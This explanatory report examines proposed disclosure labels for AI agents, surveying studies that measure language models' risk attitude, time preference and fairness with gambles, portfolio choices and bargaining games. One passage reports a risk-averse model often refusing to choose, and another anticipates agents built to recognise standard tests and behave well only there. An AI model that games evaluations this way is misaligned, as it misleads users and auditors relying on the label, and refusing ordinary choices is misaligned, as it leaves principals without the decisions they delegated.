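# Behavioural disclosure labels for AI agents that make consequential choices

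## What a behavioural label is, and the argument for one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying or booking. Agents usually run on the same large language models as chatbots, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. While a chatbot returns text and waits for the next message, an agent receives a goal and picks the steps itself, such as searching booking sites, comparing prices and paying with stored card details (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, *Designing Loyalty*, 2026). Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and other large companies have built such agents into their browsers and apps.

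The person or organization for whom an agent acts is its principal. The term comes from the law and economics of human agents, such as brokers and lawyers, where scholars have long observed that instructions cannot cover every situation. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites a standard American summary of agency law for the point that a principal's control is incomplete in practice, because no agent carries out commands mindlessly and perfectly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the goals that designers specify for AI with contracts, which cannot provide for every event. Buchanan and Foster (2026) apply the idea to users in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Someone who delegates cannot state her preferences for every decision that will come up, so the agent's default determines whatever she leaves unspecified.

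A disposition is a default tendency that settles a choice when an agent's instructions leave it open. The three that matter here are risk attitude, time preference and fairness tendency. They matter most in consequential choices, which materially affect someone's money, health, rights or opportunities.

### Three tasks and what they leave open

Suppose Nadia has 20,000 euros in savings and little spare time. She asks an agent to invest the savings sensibly, book her a trip to Lisbon in May, and buy a particular used car at a good price.

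Buchanan and Foster give an example that fits the first task. One portfolio has an expected return of 5% a year with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other has 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. Standard deviation measures how far returns spread around their average. If returns follow a bell curve, the first portfolio will return between −5% and 15% in about two years out of three, and the second between −8% and 32%. The second earns 1,400 euros more on Nadia's savings in an average year. Both portfolios fit the word "sensibly", so the agent's risk attitude determines the choice. Risk attitude is how much expected gain the agent gives up to avoid uncertainty.

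Nadia has airline points that would take 150 euros off this fare or 200 euros off a flight next year, and she hasn't told the agent which she prefers. Whether it spends the points now depends on its time preference, meaning how much less it values a benefit because it comes later. The agent must also choose between a tight connection and a long wait, which depends on its attitude to risk. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two travellers who hate airports equally and hate missing flights equally, yet one arrives three hours early and the other one hour early.

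Suppose Nadia would pay up to 9,000 euros for the car, the seller would accept 8,000, and the agent has guessed both figures. There are 1,000 euros of gain to divide. An agent with a strong fairness tendency, which gives up some of its principal's gain to make a division more equal, may settle at 8,500 when harder bargaining would have brought the price to 8,200. The same tendency can lead an agent to reject unequal offers. If the seller holds out for 8,900, such an agent refuses, and Nadia loses a deal that would have left her 100 euros better off.

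The agent has not disobeyed any instructions or made an arithmetic mistake. Real agents do fill such gaps differently. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and told three models of that year to "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person". Offered the same eight fitness watches, one model bought one particular Fitbit 45% of the time, and the other two bought it about 25% of the time. The experiment concerns product preferences, which are outside the three dispositions, but the mechanism is the same. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) makes the related point that an instruction just to buy headphones gives an agent too little context to shop well.

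A mismatch is a difference between the agent's disposition and the principal's that leads to a choice the principal would not have made. A mismatch is not always a reason to keep the task. If the agent spends Nadia's points now when she would have waited, she is 50 euros worse off, but she may accept that to save an evening of comparing flights. If the agent puts her savings in the riskier portfolio when she would have picked the calmer one, the hour she saves may not make up for years of unwanted risk. If it doesn't, she has over-delegated, meaning that by her own preferences, and counting the effort saved, she would have done better to keep the choice. Under-delegation is the opposite error, keeping a choice that she would have done better to hand over.

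### The label

A behavioural label is a short, standardized statement of an agent's measured dispositions, shown to a person before they delegate to it. Its figures are based on revealed preferences, which testers infer from the agent's choices, rather than stated preferences, which they would get by asking the model. The sample label below is for an imaginary agent, and all its figures are made up.

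| When you leave it open, this agent | |
|---|---|
| Risk | gives up an even chance of 100 or nothing for a sure 40 or more |
| Time | gives up 100 in a year for 90 or more today |
| Fairness | keeps 60 for you when it divides 100 with a stranger, and refuses offers that leave you less than 20 |
| Test | version 3.1, no instructions about risk, time or fairness |

The gamble in the first line is worth 50 on average, so this agent gives up as much as 10 to avoid the uncertainty. Nadia can ask herself what is the smallest sure sum she would take instead of the gamble. If her answer is 48, the agent is more cautious than she is, and she can make the investment decision herself, write a more exact instruction or look for a different agent.

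The last line matters because dispositions are specific to a model version and a setting. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of one model with the official release, the model's preference for products in the bottom row of the page changed to a preference for the top row. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, proposes that any certificate of an agent's behaviour name the model version, its standing instructions, its tools and its field of use, and lapse when any of these changes.

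Several existing kinds of disclosure resemble a behavioural label. The simplest is a notice that one is dealing with an AI, which some American states require of chatbots. Such notices are popular. In *Building Trust* (2026), a study of labels for medical AI, 94% of participants agreed that health systems should inform patients about their use of AI tools. But people can't learn from such a notice how the AI would choose.

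An accuracy score requires a right answer. When Allouah and colleagues offered otherwise identical products at slightly different prices, one model failed to pick the cheapest about 9% of the time, which is a plain error that an accuracy score can record. But neither of Nadia's two portfolios is the correct choice in the abstract, as Buchanan and Foster stress, and a model can reason well without sharing her preferences. Safety reports cover other behaviour. According to Chen and colleagues, the usual tests check whether a model refuses a harmful request, avoids a stereotype or makes up a fact.

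A behavioural label is most easily confused with a statement of whose interests an agent serves. Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to disclose referral fees and similar ties, and they imagine a travel agent that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* lists a duty of loyalty among its principles, and Consumer Reports asks for full disclosure of fees before a user opens an account. These proposals address conflicts of interest, but an agent whose maker earns nothing from the booking can still choose a connection that Nadia would never have risked.

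### Who has proposed something close

No published proposal appears to put the three dispositions on one label for consumers. The idea combines economists' calls to test the preferences of AI agents with proposals to document AI systems for the people who use them.

Clatterbuck and colleagues come closest to proposing such a label, though only for risk. They imagine a menu of AI travel agents, from very cautious to risk-neutral. Developers test each agent in simulations or with trial users, then publish the percentage of flights missed, the average time spent in airports and the spread of expenses. The idea is modelled on the rules for the 401(k), the American workplace retirement account, which require plan operators to show past returns over one, five and ten years beside a market benchmark, in a format that makes the options easy to compare. The paper reprints one brokerage's table, in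 which a conservative portfolio would have earned 8.1% a year with a worst loss of 14%, and an aggressive one 10.0% with a worst loss of 44.4%.

The percentage of missed flights in an agent's track record reflects both its willingness to accept tight connections and how well it forecasts delays. A line on the label, such as the sure sum the agent takes in place of a gamble with known odds, comes closer to isolating its attitude to risk, but is further from anything Nadia cares about. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that track records suit agents with preset risk profiles and are harder to compile for agents that adapt to each user, a limit that the label shares.

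Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards where developers or evaluators would publish each shopping agent's "choice profile", including its sensitivity to price, ratings and position on the page. People could use the dashboards to choose or audit agents. Other proposals are meant for professionals. Buchanan and Foster recommend their own test procedure to anyone who evaluates agents. Chen and colleagues want evaluators to estimate agents' preferences from economic games before release, and suggest certificates and insurance as incentives for companies to cooperate.

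In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) writes for organizations that buy AI systems. Park asked two versions of one model, from before and after its developer trained it toward chosen values, to rank five groups with a stake in a business decision. The earlier version put shareholders first in 69% of trials and customers first in 8%, while the later version put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Buyers cannot know which ranking a product will give unless they measure it, so Park wants procurement to test behaviour as well as capability.

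Proposals for consumer labels have covered other things. *Building Trust* reports on sessions of five and a half hours in which 159 people in Michigan divided points among ten possible items for a label on medical AI. Privacy came first, followed by whether the tool works for all patients, whether it meets standards of safety and effectiveness, how clinicians use it, and whether it improves health. None of these five items is a disposition, but the participants were thinking of tools that assist a doctor, not agents that would make decisions for them.

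### The argument in seven premises

The case for the label runs as follows.

1. AI agents have dispositions that differ from one agent to another and that testers can measure.
2. The measurements predict what agents do in use.
3. People over-delegate partly because they cannot see these dispositions.
4. People would read and understand a label that showed them.
5. Having understood it, they would choose differently, and better by their own preferences.
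6. The responses of companies that sell agents would not undo the benefit.
7. No other remedy makes the label unnecessary.

There is a case for a standardized behavioural label, because it would lead people to delegate fewer choices that they would do better to make themselves.

The benefit depends on all of the first six premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only about a one in four chance that all six were true. Most of them can be partly true, though, which would reduce the benefit without eliminating it.

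Existing measurements make the first premise initially plausible. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play poker and found that the most cautious chose to enter about 18% of hands and the boldest about 45%. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), however, reports that its models cluster in a narrow part of the range that people cover. If agents are that similar, a label would help Nadia less in choosing among them, but it could still show her how much their attitudes to risk differ from her own. That matters more the further her attitude lies outside the cluster.

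A measurement of an agent's behaviour in a game may not predict what it does elsewhere. Knowing that an agent chose a sure 40 over a gamble is useful only if the same agent is about as cautious with Nadia's savings. Chen and colleagues accept that a behavioural profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside the games used to build it.

The word "partly" in the third premise limits what a label can do. People may delegate because they are busy or because they trust computers, and a label can remove only the over-delegation that comes from not knowing the agent's tendencies. The label must also reach people when they most want to hand off the task. Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing about conflicts of interest, object that disclosure works only for consumers who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative to turn to. Even a label that people understand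 could make them delegate too little, for example by frightening Nadia into booking every flight herself.

Companies would have reason to look good on the test. Chen and colleagues foresee a software layer that recognizes the standard games and plays them fairly. They would treat it the way the law treats devices that cheat emissions tests.

The seventh premise is separate from the chain, because a label could work as intended and still be unnecessary. Buchanan and Foster trained one model further until its choices closely matched preset levels of risk tolerance, which suggests that a company might fit the agent to Nadia so that she wouldn't need to read a label. Genasci Smith and colleagues would instead place a legal duty of loyalty on developers and on the companies that offer agents to the public.

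## Measuring risk attitude, time preference and fairness in AI agents

Testers have to infer a label figure such as "a sure 40 or more" from an agent's choices. Economists have long done this with people by offering two options, changing the terms a little at a time, and noting where the person switches. The same method works on language models. Most studies test a model without the tools, memory and standing instructions of a finished agent, so their figures describe only the model that makes the agent's choices.

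### Risk: a rule fitted to portfolio choices

In each question, Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between two portfolios, A and B, described by expected return and standard deviation. The models had to reply with a single letter. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. When estimating risk attitude, Buchanan and Foster excluded pairs in which one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk, because those choices don't show how a model trades return against risk.

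A language model picks its next word, or here its next letter, by giving every candidate a score and converting the scores into probabilities. If "A" scores 1 higher than "B", A is about 2.7 times as likely, and if it scores 2 higher, A is about 7.4 times as likely. Buchanan and Foster prove that this conversion is mathematically identical to a model that economists have used since the 1970s. In that model, a person gives each option a utility, which is a number for how much they value it, and picks the option with the highest utility after random noise is added. The language model's scores can therefore stand in for utilities. Seven of the twelve models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and read the scores directly. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Buchanan and Foster asked each question 20 times and estimated the scores from how often each letter came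 up.

The order of the options distorts the scores, so every question went to the model twice, with the portfolios swapped. Suppose "A" scores 2 higher than "B" in the original order and 1 lower after the swap. Half the difference between 2 and −1 is 1.5, and that part of the gap comes from the portfolios. The remaining 0.5 is a bonus for the letter or its place in the list, and Buchanan and Foster discard it. To the corrected gaps they fit this rule:

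V = m − bR, where R = s² + m²

V is utility, m is expected return and s is standard deviation, both in percent. R is the average squared return, which grows with risk, and b is the model's aversion to risk. If b is 0, V depends only on expected return. If b is 0.005, a standard deviation of 20% lowers V by 2 (0.005 × 400), the same as losing two percentage points of expected return, and a standard deviation of 40% lowers it by 8. To find b, Buchanan and Foster estimate how strongly the score gap responds to differences in R and in m, then divide the first estimate by the second. The division cancels out decisiveness, so models that make the same trade-off get the same b, however decisive they are.

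If portfolio A returns 6% with a deviation of 15%, and portfolio B returns 12% with a deviation of 35%, then R is 261 for A (15² + 6²) and 1,369 for B (35² + 12²). V is 6 − 261b for A and 12 − 1,369b for B, and the two are equal when b = 6/1,108, or about 0.0054. A chooser picks B if its b is below that value and A if it is above.

| Model | b | Fitted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | B |
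| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | B |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | B |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | B |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | B |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | B |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | B |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | too close to call |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | A |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | A |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | A |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | A |

Every b is positive, and the largest is nearly four times the smallest. The choices in the table are tendencies. At the usual setting for randomness, the fitted rule predicts that GPT-4o picks A about two times in three and Gemma 4 picks B about four times in five.

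A fourfold range does not always lead to different choices. Nadia's agent had to choose between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% deviation and one with a 12% return and a 20% deviation. By this rule, an agent switches to the safer portfolio when b reaches 7/419, or about 0.017. No model in the table has a b that high, so all twelve would have put her savings in the riskier portfolio. If she wanted the safer one, comparing their labels wouldn't have helped her find a model that would choose it.

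### How consistent the choices are

A fitted b means little if the choices used to estimate it are incoherent. Buchanan and Foster ran six tests, each with a maximum score of 1.

| Test | What it checks | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer is one of the letters offered | 0.76 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely | 0 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1 for every model |
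| Transitivity | A model that ranks X over Y and Y over Z also ranks X over Z | 0.86 to 1 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio improves in small steps, the choice passes through a point of indifference | 1 for every model |
| Independence | A third portfolio, worse than both, leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models never favoured a plainly worse portfolio and seldom ranked portfolios in a circle, but they did badly on independence, which tests whether adding a useless third option shifts the odds between the other two. A score of 0.5 means the odds shift threefold, and Gemma 4's 0.12 means they shift about fifteenfold. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, partly because the scores it gives change little in response to anything. A given difference in value moves them about a fortieth as much as it moves Gemma 4's.

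Buchanan and Foster point out that a bias toward one letter is harmless when the two portfolios are identical but can do harm when they differ. In 14% of trade-offs between risk and return, the open-weight models picked the same position in both orders, so position decided the choice. The share was 42% for portfolios of about equal value and zero where one portfolio was better on both risk and return. Position therefore interferes with the close decisions that an agent's risk attitude is supposed to determine.

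Wording is a bigger problem for a label. Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimates for the open-weight models with two other versions of the question, a compact table and a paraphrase that used "select" for "choose". Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Ministral fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 in both versions. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0058 in the paraphrase and to 0.00015 in the table, so it would switch from portfolio A to portfolio B when offered the same two. Much of the fourfold range comes from how particular models respond to one phrasing. A label based on the original question would have presented Ministral as the most cautious of the twelve models, but under the paraphrase it is in the middle of the open-weight group.

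The single-letter answer also measures a model's choice before any reasoning, but agents commonly reason in writing before they act. When four of the models had to write an explanation first, b fell by more than 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B. All four also became more biased toward a position in the list.

One experiment gives grounds for trusting the method. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its scores would match a chosen b, then measured it on questions it had not seen in training. The measured value was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. Given the tiny standard errors, both misses are too large to be chance, but they are far too small to matter to an investor. The training took under an hour for one target and two and a half hours for the other. It nearly eliminated the position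 bias, although the more cautious version scored lower than the original on independence (0.80 against 0.92). The test therefore detects a definite risk attitude when a model has one, but it remains unclear whether an ordinary model has one that stays the same when the wording changes.

### Newer models are closer to risk-neutral

None of the twelve models is now its developer's leading one. The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from the summer of 2024, as do Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured models from later in 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

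In their basic question, the model chooses between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They ask the question 50 times for each of the eleven sure amounts. The amount at which the model switches from the gamble to the sure amount is its certainty equivalent, the quantity in the first line of the sample label. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a lower figure means more caution.

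Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. On the label's scale, GPT-4.1 would trade an even chance of 100 or nothing for a sure 38, and GPT-5.6 for a sure 47. Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as exact risk neutrality, presumably because a risk-neutral chooser that takes the sure amount in a tie switches between 9 and 10. The smaller models changed less steadily. The smallest GPT-5.4 model was more cautious than its GPT-4 predecessor, but by GPT-5.6 all three sizes were within half a token of neutral.

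They also became steadier. Four current models faced 37 rewordings of the question and 31 versions with an extra sentence that should make no difference, such as a note that a financial adviser will review the answer. For GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, the certainty equivalent barely moved, even after setting aside nothing but the most erratic fifth of the versions. Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Its figure moved by almost one token when the options changed order and by about one and a half when all the sure amounts appeared together instead of one at a time, which is about 7 on the label's scale of 100. (One sentence of the paper calls Opus 5 more stable than the rest, but the figures measure variation, so it is the least stable of the four.)

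Mikaelson and colleagues attribute both trends to newer models' tendency to calculate the expected value of each option and pick the larger. A model that does this will give the same answer however the question is framed. GPT-5.6 calculated expected value even when the scenario involved legal limits or goods other than money. Opus 5 was more averse to risk and more responsive to the setting, and Opus 5.5 was so risk-averse that it often refused to choose.

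The same pattern appears in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). Five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose between a gamble and a sure amount. They took the gamble on at least 94% of trials when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and on at most 10% when it was lower. They were cautious mainly when the two were equal, in which case most models took the sure amount. They also showed little loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The estimated weight on losses ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means no loss aversion.

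Risk attitude is easier to measure in the newest models, but there is less variety to report. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, and they note that people treat small probabilities differently and that models may too. A certainty equivalent for a coin toss may therefore not describe how an agent handles a small chance of a large loss, such as the one Nadia faces with her tight connection in Lisbon.

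### Time preference

A discount factor, d, is the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps when it arrives one period later. In exponential discounting, this fraction is the same for every period, so a benefit x that arrives after t periods is worth dᵗx today. The sample label describes an agent that values 100 in a year the same as 90 today, so its d is 0.9 a year. This agent would save Nadia's airline points, because 200 euros next year is worth 180 to it today, which is more than the 150 euros from spending them now. An agent with a d below 0.75 would spend them now.

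Many people put extra weight on the present. Present-biased discounting models this by multiplying the value of any delayed reward by a further factor k, so x received after t years is worth k × dᵗx. If k is 0.7 and d is 0.9, the 200 euros next year are worth 126 today, less than the 150 available now, so the agent spends the points. If the choice is between 150 euros in five years and 200 in six, the values are 62 and 74. The agent therefore plans to wait, but its choice reverses as the date approaches.

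A single discount rate on a label would not show whether an agent discounts exponentially or is present-biased. Suppose an exponential agent multiplies the value of a reward by d = 0.63 for each year of delay, while a present-biased agent multiplies it by d = 0.9 for each year and by a further k = 0.7 if there is any delay at all. Both would accept 63 today instead of 100 in a year. Instead of 100 in two years, the exponential agent would accept about 40 today, but the present-biased agent would want at least 57 or so. A tester needs to measure at least two delays to tell them apart.

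*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, estimates models' patience from a job search task. The model plays an unemployed worker who collects a benefit and receives one job offer a day. If the worker accepts, it earns that wage permanently. If it refuses, it collects the benefit for another day and receives a new offer the next. More patient workers hold out for higher wages, so the paper infers a model's discount factor from the lowest wage it accepts.

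Suppose the benefit is 50 a day, offers are either 90 or 100 with equal chance, and today's offer is 90. Refusing costs 40 today and brings an even chance of earning 10 more every day from tomorrow. The two options are worth the same when 90 = 50(1 − d) + 95d, so the break-even daily discount factor, d, is about 0.89. Only a worker more patient than that would refuse the 90. Cook and colleagues also tell the model that the worker may die on any given day, which is another reason to accept an offer sooner. If that chance is 5%, the break-even d rises to about 0.94.

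Cook and colleagues had expected the models to be impatient, because developers train them to satisfy the user straight away. But nearly all the models sometimes accepted jobs that paid less than the benefit. No degree of impatience can explain that, because the worker is worse off from the first day onward. Larger models made the mistake less often, while the versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 trained to reason did worse than the plain version. Cook and colleagues still estimated discount factors, but they describe the responses as "less consistently rationalizable" than those in their games about dividing money, and the preferences as "more fragile".

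Another weakness of the set-up as a test for a label is that the worker's instructions are to maximize lifetime income, which already determines how to weigh tomorrow's wage against today's. A model that takes a poor offer may have ignored the instructions or miscalculated. A label should report the model's default time preference, which would show only if the instructions left that weighting open.

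*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) used simpler questions that avoid the arithmetic. It gave twelve models a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked for the number of the first question on which the model would wait. It then repeated the list under different instructions. Its main measure, "manipulability", is the average discount factor when the model is told to be future-oriented minus the average when it is told to be present-oriented. The list can only measure discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so manipulability can be at most 0.33.

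Only two models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, came close to the maximum. Some others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. The answers of GPT-4o and a small Llama model varied so widely that Mazyaki and colleagues compare such models to random number generators. Grok-3 and one of Google's models gave the same answer on every trial, but this does not prove that they have a real time preference, because a model that always names question 4 would be just as consistent.

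Manipulability measures how well an agent follows an instruction, so it cannot replace the agent's default behaviour on the label. It would still be useful to include, because someone who finds an agent too impatient could tell it to "wait for the larger reward" and would want to know whether that works. But the stakes in these tests were a few cents, and all the models tested are now old.

More recent work has studied time preference in models' internal activity. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) found a pattern of activity in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B that separates short-term from long-term answers. By strengthening or weakening this pattern, they moved the point at which the model switches from a smaller, earlier sum to a larger, later one, in both directions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions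 in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar two-way shift. These results suggest that a model can have a time preference definite enough to locate and adjust, but they don't measure the time preferences of the agents that people use.

### Fairness tendency

Economists measure fairness with two games about dividing a sum of money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses it. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. In the standard dictator game, the second player must accept the split. In the version of the dictator game that Cook and colleagues gave to language models, the second player can refuse, but the first player then keeps everything. A purely selfish first player therefore offers nothing in the dictator game and the smallest amount the other player will accept in the ultimatum game.

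To turn offers into a measure of fairness, Cook and colleagues use a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If the first player offers a share p of the pot, the split is worth this much to that player:

U = (1 − p) − g × max(1 − 2p, 0) − e × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the player keeps. The second is a penalty for ending up with more than the other player, scaled by g (guilt), and the third is a penalty for ending up with less, scaled by e (envy). If g is 1.5, keeping everything is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, offering 20% is worth 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and offering half is worth 0.5, so the player offers half. If g is 0.2, keeping everything is worth 0.8 and offering half is still worth 0.5, so the player offers nothing. The best offer jumps from nothing to half when g passes 0.5.

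Cook and colleagues tested open-weight models, most of them small. They report g as a logarithm. Converted back, it is between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models whose parameters they could estimate, and about 0.2 for the ninth, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. They could not estimate parameters for Google's Gemma 3 because it offered nothing every time. For people, they cite average values of g and e between 0.4 and 0.5, so most of these models appear more averse to inequality than people are. The exact sizes matter less, because any g above 0.5 makes an even split the best choice, and the difference between 1.5 and 3.7 affects only how rarely a model offers something other than half.

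The formula also connects envy with the refusals on the sample label. A player choosing between a share s and nothing accepts the share if s is at least e/(1 + 2e). Refusing offers below 20 out of 100 therefore corresponds to an e of one third. Cook and colleagues' estimates of e run from about 1.1 to 3.3, which would mean refusing anything below 34% to 43%. But these estimates are weak evidence about refusals, because they come only from how seldom models offered more than half in the dictator game, where they had no offers to refuse.

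The offers depended heavily on how Cook and colleagues described the game. In one version they disguised it as a foreign-exchange trade, where a trader may sell a position at a discount and the selfish choice is still to give nothing away. Both Llama 4 models' offers then fell to zero, and other models also moved toward self-interest. The researchers conclude from the models' written reasoning that the disguise worked partly by steering the models away from what they had learned about the famous experiment. Giving a model a fictional personality explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but under 6% in the other models' offers.

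The disguised version is arguably the better guide for Nadia's used-car purchase, since buying a car is more like a trade than like sharing a windfall. A label based on the undisguised game could warn her about generosity that the agent never shows in a sale. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) likewise found that preferences from standard tests did not consistently predict play in three games about shared resources.

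Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, ran the ultimatum game with six models, pots from $10 to $10,000, and both human and AI opponents. Average offers ranged from 7.5% of the pot for GPT-5 mini to 68% for the small model Llama 3.2. People typically offer 40% to 50%.

With each tenfold increase in the pot, offers fell by about 5 percentage points for the DeepSeek and Mistral models, 9 for the larger Llama and 13 for the smaller one, while Gemma's rose by 6 and GPT-5 mini's stayed flat. Facing a person instead of an AI raised DeepSeek's offers by 27 points and lowered Gemma's by 24. Araujo and Uhlig could explain most of the variation in four of the models using the stake and the type of opponent, so these models behaved regularly, though no single number describes their behaviour.

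The smallest share that a model would accept varied just as widely, from 0.2% for GPT-5 mini to 47% for Mistral. These figures fit the second half of the label's fairness line better than any dictator game result, because they indicate which offers a model would refuse. But they come from answers about a hypothetical offer, and a label built on revealed preferences would need actual refusals.

A generous offer in the ultimatum game may also have little to do with fairness. In their written explanations, many models treated refusal as the main danger and offered more money to avoid it. Mistral once advised keeping $1 and offering $9. A much smaller offer would probably have been accepted, so counting this one as evidence of fairness would mistake poor strategy for a value.

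### When the money belongs to someone else

When people play the dictator game, they give away their own money, so economists treat the gift as a sign of fairness. An agent bargaining for Nadia gives up her money, not its own, if it pays 8,500 euros for a car it could have bought for 8,200. "Fair" could then mean an even split between Nadia and the seller, or it could mean acting in Nadia's interest. The Fehr-Schmidt formula assumes that the player who chooses also keeps the money, so it cannot distinguish the two meanings.

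Some models do give away less of a person's money than of their own. In the ordinary dictator game of Cook and colleagues, Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout each offered about 1% when they advised the first player and about 44% when they played that role themselves. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, the larger Llama offered an AI opponent about 92% of a $10 pot when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a person. A tester who only had these models play with their own money would have reported them as generous and missed that they offer far less when a person stands to lose money.

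Trying to keep a larger share can hurt the principal, because the other side may reject the offer. DeepSeek advised people to offer an AI opponent about 10%, but it wanted more than that when it was the responding player. Araujo and Uhlig use each model's own demands to estimate what an AI opponent would accept, and calculate that people who followed DeepSeek's advice would forfeit all their potential gains because every deal would fail. Against human opponents, whom they assume to refuse less than 25%, GPT-5 mini's advice would forfeit about 92% of the potential gains for the same reason. Their measure of forgone gains therefore does not distinguish generous offers from greedy ones that fail, and a low fairness score would not guarantee that an agent bargains well.

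In both studies, the model either plays for itself or advises someone by suggesting a figure. An agent that buys a car is in neither role, since it acts alone with somebody else's money. A fairness line would have to be measured in that situation, and would need to state the size of the deal and whether the other side is a person or another agent. It would also have to avoid presenting an even split as better or worse than an uneven one, because an agent that splits the gain evenly is a good match for Nadia if she would do the same.

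### Which disposition suits a label best

Risk attitude is the most reliable candidate for the label. It has a unit that people can compare with their own answer, and changes in wording hardly affect it for three of the four current models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested most thoroughly. The certainty equivalent would be a better measure to print than b, which buyers would not understand and which shifted with the phrasing in several of the models that Buchanan and Foster measured. For a model like Claude Opus 5, the label should give a range.

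Risk attitude is the closest to ready for a label, followed by fairness, provided that the fairness test casts the model as someone's agent. Time preference is the furthest from ready, because the job-search task does not separate impatience from errors, and the simpler lists have covered only small stakes and old models. This order is inconvenient for the label's supporters, because the newest models differ least from one another in risk attitude.

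## Whether a test score predicts what an agent will do

A label can help Nadia only if its score holds across different wordings of the question, domains such as money, health and travel, set-ups (the agent's standing instructions, tools and reasoning settings), and updates to the model. Most of the research on these four requirements concerns risk attitude.

### Wording

Some current models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, already meet the requirement on wording, because their certainty equivalents stay steady when the wording changes. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, made much the same choices regardless of the order of the options or whether the question described gains or losses. Conversational models changed their choices with both, and also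 chose differently when they read the odds than when they saw a record of past outcomes. Ge and colleagues compared pairs of open models and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor in the difference between the groups.

Doing arithmetic keeps a model's choices steady only in tasks that arithmetic can settle. Mikaelson and colleagues also gave models short stories in which the worse outcome was a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. Rewording these stories moved the switching point by the equivalent of roughly 15 to 24 points on the label's 100-point scale. In other stories, the bad outcome had a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing, and rewording moved the switching point by at most 6 points. The instruction "Invest my savings sensibly" is closer to the first kind of story because it doesn't specify whether to pursue the highest return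 or be cautious.

### Domains and stakes

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* provides the most favourable evidence on whether a score in one domain predicts behaviour in another. Six models steered a drone through unseen wind, sorted patients by urgency and divided money among investments. In each task the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how boldly it acted at a given rating. This separates a model that misjudges a danger from one that accepts it. Five of the six kept the same rank for boldness, to within one position, across all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

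The models' absolute thresholds varied between tasks even where their ranking was stable, so "more cautious than most agents" would be safer to print on a label than "a sure 40 or more". Five models is also a very small sample, and the strong agreement appears only when Grok 4 is left out.

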